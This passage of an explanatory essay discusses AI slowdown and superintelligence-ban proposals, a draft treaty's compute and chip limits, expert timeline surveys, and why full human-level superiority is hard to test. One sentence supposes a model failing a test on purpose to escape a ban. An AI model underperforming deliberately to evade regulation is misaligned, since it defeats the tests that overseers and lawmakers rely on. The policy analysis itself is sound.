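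The fog comparison is strong if slowing down doesn't help the driver see better. Amodei would answer that it does help somewhat, because researchers use the extra time to learn from current models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his idea of checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain capability, developers would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. This would turn a slowdown into a conditional stop, provided that the evidence was reliable and someone could refuse permission.

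### Proposals to stop before superintelligence

Other proposals set the line much closer to full superiority. In October 2025, researchers and public figures issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people have since signed it. The signatories describe superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

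In the United States, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", which draws the line at human control rather than at intelligence.

A ban on superintelligence can be enforced only if it applies before superintelligence exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes such a ban. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but would halt progress before AI could automate AI research.

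Their draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Some models that were already public in 2025 exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but it imposes extra duties on such models rather than a ban.

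The treaty would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the upper limit. A secret group could therefore exceed that limit only slowly, or by linking many hidden clusters.

A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after three years a training run at the limit will achieve what would have taken about 23 times as much computing power when the limit was set. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, though this is much harder to monitor than chips. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so their plan requires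 both countries to take part, followed by nearly all others.

They admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they choose a low limit and accept losing some harmless and useful AI rather than having to find the exact point at which AI becomes dangerous. Even the people most worried about superintelligence draw their practical line far below AI that is smarter than humans in every way.

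### How the expected date depends on the question

Surveys show that people disagree widely about when AI will be better than humans at everything. Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

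*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked both a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
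|---|---|---|
| Independent experts cited by Scher and colleagues | AI automates AI research | From 2028 to 2033 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in non-physical occupations | 2050, if by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if by 2100 |

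The two AI Impacts dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the median date is 69 years later for occupations than for tasks. Respondents may think of easier examples when asked about tasks, or remember more of what a job involves when asked about occupations. Either way, forecasts of when machines could do everything depend heavily on how the question is worded.

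The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Its experts gave that about an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40%. But these dates may be too late. The institute says recent results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress, and the AI Impacts survey is three years old.

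Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI could outperform people at all tasks. The question ties the risk to full superiority but doesn't specify when the danger would begin, so respondents who expected a catastrophe years before AI reached that level could give the same answer as those who expected one years after.

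### Whether anyone could see full superiority in time

Testing an AI on a sample of tasks could not prove that it is better than humans at everything, though a single loss would disprove it. If an AI beat the best available person at 300 tasks drawn at random, examiners could be 95% confident that it loses at fewer than 1% of all tasks. To be equally confident that it loses at fewer than 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 wins in a row.

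A ban on AI that is better than people at every task would be easy to avoid. A company could leave its model bad at comic verse and sell it legally, or the model itself could fail one test on purpose. Lawmakers could write "nearly every task" instead, but then they would have to judge particular abilities to decide which exceptions were harmless.

Examiners would also face the marking and timing problems that affect today's tests. By the time they finished, the developer might have used the model to build its successor.

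Thresholds for particular abilities have some of the same problems, but developers can set them early. Suppose a company needs six months to prepare protections, and its models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, as the best models have since late 2024. It would need to begin preparing when a model is 7 points short of the dangerous level. If AI doubles the pace of research, the company would need to begin 14 points short. To know which margin it needs, a company has to measure how fast capability is rising as well as its current level.

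The share of AI research that AI does, the pace of progress and the size of training runs are all easier to track than whether AI has surpassed humans in every way. A government can't tell from any of these measures where the danger begins, but it can act without knowing that. Suppose a year's delay would forgo 1 unit of benefits and a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. The government would still have to estimate that reduction, which people disagree widely about, but it wouldn't have to know whether AI had surpassed humans at every skill.
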